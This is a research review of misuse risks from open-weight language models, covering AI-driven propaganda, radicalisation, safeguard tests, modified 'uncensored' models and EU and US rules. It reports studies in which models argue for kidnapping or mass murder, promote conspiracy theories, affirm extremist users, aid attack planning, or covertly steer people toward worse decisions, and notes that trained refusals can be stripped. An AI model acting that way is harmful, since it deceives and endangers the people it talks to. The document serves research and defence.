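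Models have improved since then. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), three of the same researchers found that newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. If a chatbot becomes twice as persuasive and everything else stays the same, the cost per persuaded person halves, but people still have to agree to talk to it.

### Operations that used closed models

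CopyCop is unusual because the type of model it uses is known. Its operator talked about his models in public and published articles without checking them for errors. A more careful group could use an open-weight model for years without leaving such clues.

As with fraud, most known cases involve closed models, whose developers can see how people use them. SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026) cites Google researchers who found that Russian cyber groups use ChatGPT and Gemini extensively, including to develop malware, set up infrastructure and create lures for attacks. This is not direct evidence about propaganda, but it shows that some groups linked to Russia still find closed models useful despite the monitoring.

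Olejnik argues that covert operations cannot safely depend on another company's computers, and wrote in 2025 that nobody had confirmed a significant state operation that relied on them. CopyCop's history partly contradicts this, since Dougan apparently used Western AI systems for about a year before his sites ran into trouble. An operator may reasonably start with the most convenient model and switch to self-hosting only after losing access.

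A closed model's developer can also steer its answers. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed almost immediately. Subtler steering would be harder to spot, but Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect it by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers. Outsiders could not do this with a private copy of an open-weight model.

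### Coordinated accounts

In the chatbot experiments, people have to come to the persuader, but large numbers of AI-run social media accounts could reach people on the platforms they already use. Olejnik cites Schroeder and colleagues, who warn of "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI agents that coordinate and adjust their behaviour to get more engagement. He notes that their paper describes a possible risk and contains no measurements.

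Language models clearly have some of the abilities that propaganda requires. Olejnik's models could maintain different political personas across 180 discussions, and small models can write far faster than people. In the undisclosed experiment on ChangeMyView, AI-written comments reportedly changed more minds than human ones, although people who post there are looking for counterarguments.

Coordinated accounts might also persuade in a way that a single chatbot cannot. If twenty apparently unrelated people make the same complaint, a reader may take it as a sign of public opinion, even if no individual comment is persuasive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that flooding social media could be more cost-effective than the chatbots they studied.

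Accounts still need readers, though, and new ones have few followers. CopyCop has had access to a language model since at least 2023 and has plenty of text, but it still relies on established influencers to spread its stories. Recorded Future found two of them sharing the same articles with identical wording within 20 minutes. The network would need influencers less if machine-run accounts could easily attract an audience. This evidence is indirect, and the group may not be very good at running automated accounts.

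The main disagreement is about whether many small exposures add up. In the basic income experiment, people who received more covert arguments were not more persuaded, which suggests that repetition alone does little. But all those arguments came from one assistant, as short asides in conversations about something else. A better test would use a simulated social network with consenting participants, randomly vary how many seemingly independent accounts make the same argument, and measure participants' opinions several weeks later.

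## Evidence on radicalisation

Radicalisation is the process by which someone comes to hold extremist beliefs or to support violence. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) is a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that works on extremism. It also counts the adoption of conspiracy theories as radicalisation, because these theories often connect a vague grievance to an extremist ideology.

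Researchers cannot ethically test directly whether a language model radicalises people, since even a very low success rate could get someone killed. They have instead tested what models will argue for, run experiments on milder beliefs and collected real cases.

### Willingness to argue for harm

The Attempt to Persuade Eval, developed by Kowal and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, gives language models three roles. The persuader is instructed to convince the listener of a statement. The listener, usually played by GPT-4o, starts with a belief in the statement of 0 to 20 out of 100 and explains its objections. The evaluator classifies each of the persuader's messages as an attempt to persuade or not, without judging whether the attempt would work. On a sample of messages, the evaluator agreed with the majority of three human raters 84% of the time.

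In 2025, Kowal and colleagues tested whether ten closed and two open-weight models would argue for 100 statements in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as kidnapping or mass murder. All of the models argued for the harmless statements, and most argued for the conspiracy theories. They differed most on the harmful acts. GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100 in its first message, while Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each argued for around 30.

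The two open-weight models were more cautious than GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly all requests to argue for the harmful acts. Qwen3-32B often neither refused nor argued for the act, and in one conversation it instead described how police investigate such crimes. Two models are too few to represent open-weight models in general. *Reproducing FAR.AI’s study on LLMs*, a small student project by Begmuratov, found that four open-weight models argued for conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases, but most closed models had done much the same.

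When Kowal and colleagues asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same 100 harmful acts, it refused every time, so it would argue for many acts that it would not help anyone commit. The instruction to persuade was in the system prompt, which the operator of a service normally writes, while the request for help came from the user. This may explain part of the difference. Someone who hosts a model privately writes both the system prompt and the user messages.

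Developers can close this gap. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for fewer than 10% of the harmful acts. Gemini 3 Pro argued for about 90% on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one. This was a reversal for Google. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) found that a late version of Gemini 2.5 had become much less willing to argue for such acts after FAR.AI reported the problem. The 2026 update included no open-weight models.

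These improvements affect the marginal risk of open-weight models. In 2025, an extremist could often get persuasive text from an unmodified closed model. If closed models reliably refuse, a modified open-weight model adds more to what an extremist can do.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

The experiments on people most closely related to radicalisation are about conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,996 American adults to name a theory they were unsure about, such as whether the September 11 attacks were an inside job. Each person rated their belief from 0 to 100, talked for about five to ten minutes with a model that argued for or against the theory, and then rated their belief again.

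| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

All the persuaders were closed models. The experiments had no control group, but in earlier studies with this design, people who chatted about something else hardly changed their beliefs.

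Models were about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them, although debunking produced more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promoting the theories moved 7% that far. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made no significant difference, because the standard version already argued for the theory in 97% of conversations.

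GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its effect by about two thirds. Some effect remained because a model can mislead people with carefully selected facts. But a propagandist who runs an open-weight model can leave that instruction out.

Everyone whose model had promoted a theory was then debriefed. They learned that the AI might have lied to them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is reassuring about the study's ethics but less so about real misuse, because the correction came within minutes from a model that had the full transcript. Someone talking to a privately hosted model would rarely get anything like it. Because everyone received the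 correction, the experiments also could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

People were more reluctant to spread their new beliefs than to hold them. In the fourth experiment, debunking reduced the share of people willing to post in favour of their theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by at most 8.8 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

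Believing more strongly that the government is hiding something is still far from supporting violence. Costello and colleagues also excluded people who already firmly believed or rejected their theory, so the results do not show whether a model can strengthen a committed believer's conviction. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while political views and religiosity made no reliable difference.

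### Chatbots that agree with extremists

A chatbot could also contribute to radicalisation by agreeing with what a user already thinks. To test this, ISD analysts posed as people who were curious about antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant ideas, already believed them, or wanted to act on them. They collected 1,800 replies from ten chatbots and scored each reply's risk from 1 to 5.

About one in 30 replies from the nine mainstream chatbots was high-risk. The companion apps Nomi and Replika affirmed the user's view without challenging it in 49% and 42% of replies, compared with 3% to 7% for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek-R1. Part of this difference may be because the analysts had configured the companions as "edgy" and judgement-free friends. The average risk score of the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 to 2.1 over a conversation. This may be because the safeguards weakened, but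 the analysts also improvised harder questions when they noticed a weakness.

Dukić and colleagues classed only one chatbot, DeepSeek-R1, as open-weight, and it usually challenged extremist ideas. DeepSeek did worse in a 2026 test about planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbot ended its advice on choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" In the same test, Character.AI, a closed companion service, encouraged violence seven times.

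The tenth chatbot in the ISD study was Arya, from Gab, a social network with many far-right users. It gave high-risk replies 162 times out of 180 and often added conspiracy theories that the analysts had not mentioned. Dukić and colleagues class Arya as closed, but they give Llama the same label when people use it through Meta's own chatbot, so Gab may still have built Arya from an open-weight model. Arya shows that a company can offer a chatbot that reliably voices extremist views, but we don't know how many users it has persuaded.

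Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, Jonathan Hall, has found smaller examples. In *Radicalisation threat posed by AI chatbots must be countered*, Sims describes how Hall, posing as a member of the public, found a chatbot that glorified Islamic State. John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI* quotes his later warning that terrorist chatbots already exist, "presented as fun and satirical models". Neither article identifies the models behind the chatbots.

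### Attacks and plots

The clearest case of encouragement dates from 2021, when a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had a long relationship with an AI "girlfriend" on Replika and believed it was an angelic being guiding his destiny. According to Dukić and colleagues, the chatbot did not explicitly advocate terrorism, but it kept affirming his fantasy. The break-in happened about a year before ChatGPT came out, so the model was almost certainly much worse at arguing than the small open-weight models of 2026. Its constant agreement probably mattered more than any skill at persuasion. A single case cannot show whether he would have acted without the chatbot.

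Most later cases are about planning. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from a think tank in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The table lists cases from ICCT and from Dukić and colleagues.

| Case | Reported use of AI | Open-weight model? | Causal role established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | Affirmed the attacker's beliefs | No | No |
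| School stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, 2025 | Planning or choosing a target | Not stated | No |
| Fertility clinic bombing in Palm Springs, California, 2025 | Planning or choosing a target | Not stated | No |
| Suspected school plot in Montreal, 2026 | Planning, according to police | Not stated | No |
| Boko Haram militants, interviews | Improving weapons and tactics | Not stated | Only by their own account |

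*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports a larger count from Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs. The organisation has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, and links them to more than 70 deaths, though AI's part in the attacks may have been small. Small Wars Journal (2025) similarly found that plotters used AI to learn techniques, picture the attack and refine their tactics. People who ask for such help have usually made up their minds already, so these cases are weak evidence about persuasion.

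None of these sources describes an attacker who used a self-hosted model. Hadley argues that a modified model on private hardware would suit terrorists almost perfectly, but he gives no example of one using it. ICCT reports that extremists share tips for getting around chatbots' safeguards, which they would hardly need if they ran modified models. They may have little reason to switch to them, since IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that four leading chatbots supplied information for hypothetical attacks despite initial refusals.

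This lack of cases is somewhat better evidence than the lack of such cases in fraud, because police usually identify an attacker and search their devices, where a downloaded model would take up several gigabytes. But public reports often leave out which AI the person used, and people who become extremists without committing a crime may never be noticed.

Official assessments reflect this mixture of worry and thin evidence. Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, called chatbot radicalisation "the most difficult problem" of the seven kinds of harm from generative AI that he considered. Part of the difficulty is legal, because prosecutors have no human speaker to charge when a chatbot glorifies terrorism. Yet Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* reports that he considered the threat theoretical without further evidence of use in practice. The plots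 since 2025 have made that judgement out of date for planning, but the evidence of persuasion in real cases has hardly grown.

### A companion or a pamphlet

Extremist pamphlets and videos have long been easy to find, so a chatbot adds to the danger only if conversation does something they cannot. Hadley thinks it does, because a model can answer doubts, encourage someone who hesitates and make them feel that somebody takes their plans seriously. He expects these small nudges to add up. Dukić and colleagues cite earlier ISD research which found that one-to-one contact matters more in radicalisation than exposure to extremist material. They add that in a private chat nobody else is there to disagree.

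However, that research dates from 2018, so it covered contact between people. A human recruiter can offer friendship, status and an introduction to a group, while a chatbot can at best imitate friendship. Hall describes how radicalisers from the British Islamist network Al-Muhajiroun picked out potential attackers and encouraged them.

People can be radicalised without a recruiter, though. Hall writes that lone actors who find terrorism through the internet now dominate the threat in Great Britain. One, who tried to bomb a Leeds hospital in 2023, had radicalised himself through TikTok and also had personal grievances. Such cases make it more plausible that a chatbot could be enough to radicalise someone, but they also show that existing material can do this, which reduces the harm a chatbot adds.

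Prior belief probably has a large effect on how easily someone is persuaded. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, covert arguments hardly changed the views of people who were using the assistant for other reasons. Someone who wants to talk about a grievance every night is a much more willing listener. A companion may therefore do more to strengthen extremist beliefs than to create them, though the conspiracy experiments did not test this.

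Hadley also answers sceptics who point out that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and widely available tools. He argues that a self-hosted model is all three. He is right about the cost, but an ordinary chatbot is simpler, and the scam compounds in Southeast Asia chose ChatGPT even though they had strong reasons to hide.

Self-hosting would matter most for someone who wants a companion that never objects. In ISD's tests, Claude consistently calmed conversations down, and the developer of a closed model can change a chatbot that eggs users on. Neither safeguard helps someone who chose an open-weight model because it agrees with them and runs it at home. Investigators who search an attacker's devices could make this risk easier to judge by publishing which model the person used and whether they first talked of violence before or after they started talking to it.

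## Tests of safeguards built into open-weight models

Only safeguards built into the weights reach everyone who downloads an open-weight model. Developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests, leave dangerous material out of its training data, try to make the model hard to alter, or build in a watermark that identifies its text. Researchers have tested data filtering and resistance to alteration mostly on biology and medicine, so the results may not carry over to persuasion.

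### Refusal training

To teach refusal, a developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. People or another model then rate its answers, and the developer trains it further to produce answers like the highly rated ones. Many developers add adversarial training: they disguise harmful requests in ways that have got past the model's refusals before, and train it to refuse those too. Refusal training can work fairly well on an unaltered model. For example, Llama 3.1 8B refused most requests in the phishing test.

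The International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that motivated users can remove trained refusals from open-weight models. Refusal training therefore mainly stops people who lack the skill or incentive to get around it, and it stops fewer of them once someone publishes a modified copy.

A developer can learn more by testing what a model could do without its refusals. OpenAI did this for the open-weight gpt-oss models it released in August 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company reported that versions retrained for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability. For persuasion, the closest equivalent is the British experiment with the reward model, and a test of refusals could not have predicted the experiment's result.

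### Filtering the training data

A model can't reveal what it never learned, no matter how users prompt it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can filter training data to keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They compiled a list of specialist terms and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the collection. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, while a milder one used a small classifier to return some of the harmless ones.

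Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on dangerous biology than a model trained on unfiltered data, and about as well on everything else. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of biology text, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training did. The retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which they acknowledge is not much in absolute terms, but they expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power. The dataset they used, together with its test questions, had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make.

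A filter can also remove single words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their classifier marked medical phrases, such as "insert the catheter", and the model learned only from the rest of the document. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the compute. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions, did slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology, and matched it on other subjects.

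Both studies found that filtering works about as well as any other method tried so far. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on proteins instead of text, with larger models losing more of the filtered ability. However, the paper calls protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem.

A model trained on filtered data can still use facts it never learned if someone supplies them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards held up when retraining and supplied facts were used together.

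### Training meant to resist alteration

Some developers try to suppress knowledge after the main training run, a technique called unlearning. The suppression tends to be shallow. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, moved the suppression into the main training run. They filtered out medical documents. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured resistance by how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. The table covers their largest models, with about 1 billion parameters. "Loss" measures how poorly a model predicts the right answer, so a smaller increase is better.

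| Method | Retraining needed (million tokens) | Increase in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 | 0.59 |

Suppression multiplied the retraining needed by 20 and damaged performance in biology, the closest subject, only slightly more than filtering alone did. The advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters. If that trend continued, a model with 8 billion parameters could be much harder to alter, but the experiments stopped at 1 billion.

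In absolute terms, the protection is still weak. Retraining the most resistant model took 0.01% as much text as its original training. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the retraining required about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or four minutes on the workstation card used in the earlier calculations.

These amounts are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in the biology study, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model predicted medical articles as well as a small unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer specialist questions, which probably takes more learning.

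### Marks that identify output

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that readers do not notice but a detector can find. In one common method, the company running a closed model makes it slightly more likely to choose certain words at each step, following a set rule. A detector uses the same rule to check whether those words appear more often than they would in text without a watermark.

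Watermarking text by adjusting how a model chooses words does not work for a downloaded model, because the user controls that step. The developer has to train the watermark's pattern into the weights, where later changes can weaken it. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested the methods available at the time and found that none reliably survived common modifications such as fine-tuning and quantisation.

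Newer watermarks survive fine-tuning better. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes one that was still detectable in 70% of texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and in 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best earlier methods. The detector was set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts, which is far too many for most platforms. If 100 of 10,000 messages came from the watermarked model after 300 steps of fine-tuning, the detector would catch about 70 of them and wrongly flag about 495 others.

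Users can also damage a watermark without meaning to. *OpenStamp* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can weaken its watermark in answers to requests, the kind of text a propagandist would ask for, even when the watermark stays strong in general text. According to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), combining several models into one may also remove a watermark. The paper introduces the first watermark designed to survive this.

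Even a durable watermark would be of limited use against fraud. Detectors need a fairly long text to find the statistical pattern, so a two-line text message may be too short. The watermark would identify the model but not the sender, and fraudsters could choose a model without one.

### Why persuasion is a hard case

Rathi and Radford begin their paper by saying that a model should not help people make biological weapons or run disinformation campaigns. Their method, filtering training data, is much better suited to preventing the first. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous comes from a small number of specialised documents, which a filter can find. But a model can learn to persuade from newspaper columns, sermons, adverts, court judgments and arguments about football, and removing all of these would make it much less useful.

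O'Brien and colleagues discuss a similar limit. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies that require no precise knowledge, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. They did not test persuasion.

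Persuasion does not fit neatly into either group because it is an ability and not just a tendency, but it seems to depend very little on rare knowledge. In the American experiment with single messages, larger models seemed to owe most of their advantage to writing clearly, staying on topic and arguing the assigned side. In the British conversations, the most persuasive strategy was to present many facts, and most of the facts useful in an argument about housing or immigration are public. If a filter removed some of them, a propagandist could supply them in the prompt.

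Filtering training data could still help in limited ways. A model trained without extremist manifestos may be worse at imitating them, and one trained without information about money laundering would be less useful to a fraudster after the victim has paid, but either could still be used to befriend a lonely person.

The newer methods face the same difficulty. To suppress persuasion during training, a developer would need persuasive text to train against, and the most closely related abilities would include explaining, advising and teaching. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering words and phrases made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, with about twice as many correct refusals as an unfiltered model. They think the filtered model recognised medical questions by their unfamiliar words. Requests for scam messages use ordinary words, so this advantage would probably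 disappear.

Screening individual messages does not solve the problem either. A bank's fraud department and a criminal posing as that department may both ring a customer about a suspicious payment, in almost the same words. The calls differ in who is making them and where the money will go, but a filter that checks only the script has no access to either fact. If it blocks the script, it also blocks the bank's training materials. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right when the same information has good and bad uses and the developer's real concern is behaviour.

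Records of what changed people's minds, like the conversations used to train the British reward model, may be the scarce resource for building persuasive models. Keeping such records private, as AISI has done with most of its transcripts, could slow down someone trying to build a more persuasive model more than removing arguments from the training data would. This protection would weaken if models trained on simulated listeners also proved more persuasive to real people.

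### How many modified models are in circulation

Most people who want a model that doesn't refuse requests can download one that somebody else has altered. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, and 8,164 copies that others had repackaged, mostly to run on ordinary hardware. About 41% of all entries had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to 338 after late 2025, as automation reduced the skill needed to make them.

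These copies can keep a model available after Hugging Face deletes the original. But three accounts had published 52% of the copies, so action against a few accounts could affect many downloads, at least until others took over the copying.

These numbers do not measure how many people use the models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads, so most models are rarely downloaded. Modification is also usually harmless. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models of all kinds received 21% of Hugging Face downloads.

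10a Labs studied use more directly by searching the code-sharing site GitHub, where it found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a model without safeguards. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that covers hacking, malware and other content as well as fraud. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. The applications averaged about seven stars, GitHub's version of a like, which suggests that few were popular. A language model did all the classification, and nobody checked its accuracy. The search also missed private projects, where careful criminals would presumably keep their work.

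According to 10a Labs, an earlier study by Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 such models, which complied with 74% of unsafe requests. Some unaltered models complied about as often in the phishing test, though the requests were different. A modified model may therefore offer little extra to a fraudster who only needs an email.

Little evidence suggests that modifying a model makes its writing worse. The faults in CopyCop's articles may have come from altering the model or from carelessness. When Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, it promoted conspiracy theories at least as persuasively as the standard version. The effect on writing quality probably depends largely on how skilfully someone makes the changes.

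### Defences on the recipient's side

Email providers and social media companies can screen messages regardless of which model wrote them. They also have some context that a filter inside the model lacks, such as the age of the sender's account, where a link leads and how many strangers received a similar message. Text alone is a weak basis for screening, since the spam filter in the German phishing study and the moderation tools tested on romance-baiting conversations missed almost everything. Even a reliable detector of AI-written text would not show which messages were malicious, because honest people also use language models to write.

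Social media companies can also look for accounts that act together by comparing their creation dates, their login locations, and the wording of their posts. Language models can rephrase a post for every account, which makes identical wording easy to avoid, but shared timing and login addresses may still reveal a network.

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Wardens* that few countermeasures to AI persuasion have been proposed, and that most are limited to datasets and classifiers. They tested a "warden", a second model that monitors a conversation as it happens and privately warns the user of possible manipulation. The warden cannot block anything, so the user still makes the decision.

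In one experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to share, which business plan to present and where to invest. In two of the four, the AI secretly tried to steer them towards a worse choice. It succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was largest for the investment, at 45 percentage points. For hiring it was 19 points and not statistically significant. Some people would have made the worse choice without any manipulation, so the 65.4% overstates the AI's influence, but this does not affect the comparison between the two groups.

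The warden also made people wary of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, the share of good decisions fell by 8.6 percentage points. If only 10 of 1,000 conversations were manipulative, wardens would prevent three or four bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones, at the rates in the experiment. This could still be worthwhile if the bad decisions would have lost people their savings and the spoiled ones did little harm. Some of the decisions counted as spoiled were also quite sensible, such as sending the AI a single file instead of giving it access to a whole folder.

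A warden can reduce manipulation even if it is less capable than the manipulator. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of conversations in which language models played the users. Manipulation succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, was one of the two wardens that best balanced catching manipulation with leaving honest advice alone. A user could therefore get warnings without sending private conversations to a company. The simulations are weaker evidence than the experiment, since the researchers found that no single model predicted people's decisions well.

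The conversations with people lasted only about ten turns, and nobody had become attached to the AI. A romance scammer has weeks to win a victim's trust and could use that time to persuade the victim to ignore the warden or switch it off. A fairer test would introduce the warden several days into a simulated friendship, like the one in the week-long WhatsApp trial, and measure whether volunteers still listened to it.

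## Rules on releasing and modifying open-weight models

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of its built-in safeguards, so a government worried about misuse might instead try to control which models developers publish and what others do with them. The European Union has the most detailed binding rules. The United States has mostly encouraged open release. China, whose developers publish the strongest open models, regulates services inside the country and offers guidance on the rest.

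### The European Union's thresholds

The EU's AI Act classifies models mainly by training compute. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the usual threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ operations, and the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵. Systemic risk means harm on a scale that could affect the whole EU.

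The company that puts a general-purpose model on the market, called its provider, must document it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers took effect a year later. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

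Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. According to LexBlog, the exemption requires a licence that lets people obtain the model without payment and use, modify and redistribute it, though the provider may take reasonable safety measures such as verifying users. A developer could therefore check who downloads a model and still qualify. But the licence must let those users pass the model on, so the check would cover only people who download it from the developer.

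| Model | Training compute (operations) | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 × 10²³ | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ (estimate) | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative estimate) | Yes |

The 8B model is well above the lower threshold, but at about one-thirteenth of the upper one. Meta must therefore provide some documentation for it. The exemptions for open-source models probably don't apply, because the Llama licence requires the very largest companies to ask for permission. Meta does not have to measure how persuasive the model is. The law presumes systemic risk only for Llama 3.1 405B, although the 8B model was more persuasive than the 405B model when a reward model chose its replies.

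### A stranger's fine-tuned copy

Under EU law, someone who modifies a model can become its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission will generally presume such an effect if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and it expects few current modifications to reach that threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider.

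A third of the 8B model's original training compute is 2.5 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it on about 9,000 persuasive conversations would take roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁸, or 190,000 times less. Using enough compute to become a provider would take about 158 years on the workstation card from the earlier calculations. If the original compute were unknown, the threshold would be a third of 10²³, which is still about 25,000 times more than the fine-tuning would use. Choosing replies with a reward model would not count as modifying the 8B model, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

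A much lower threshold would formally cover the fraudster who tunes a model, but also the clinic that tunes one on its own notes and the student who tunes one for a dissertation. The fraudster would not fill in the forms, so the paperwork would fall on users like the clinic. The authorities already have laws to use against fraudsters but lack a way to find the person responsible. Fraud is a crime throughout the EU, and since February 2025 the AI Act has also banned the use of AI for manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, with no exception for open-source systems.

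### Harmful manipulation in the code of practice

The European Commission's code of practice, which the Commission describes as a voluntary tool, sets out how providers can meet their duties. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers who follow this chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must estimate how likely and severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they must reduce it and repeat the assessment.

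The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the clearest official demand anywhere that developers assess persuasion before release. It focuses on manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, so it fits propaganda better than scams against individuals. Providers of very large open-weight models should assess manipulation, but the provider of an 8B model, which can run on a laptop, need not. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025, although they must then show another way of complying with the AI Act.

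### American policy

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, reported to President Biden on whether the government should restrict open weights. It compared the risks of open weights with those of closed models and older technology, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the evidence changed. One chapter, *Geopolitical Considerations*, warned that rival states could use American weights to strengthen their armed forces, but also that restrictions could have unpredictable effects abroad, including new limits on open models in other countries.

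Later policy has mostly followed this course. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that several earlier AI policies did not cover open models, including Biden's export rules of January 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open release.

The US government has been much more willing to intervene with closed models than with open-weight ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Nobody could switch off a model that people have already downloaded. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators complained that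 such unpredictable decisions give customers a reason to choose Chinese open-weight models instead.

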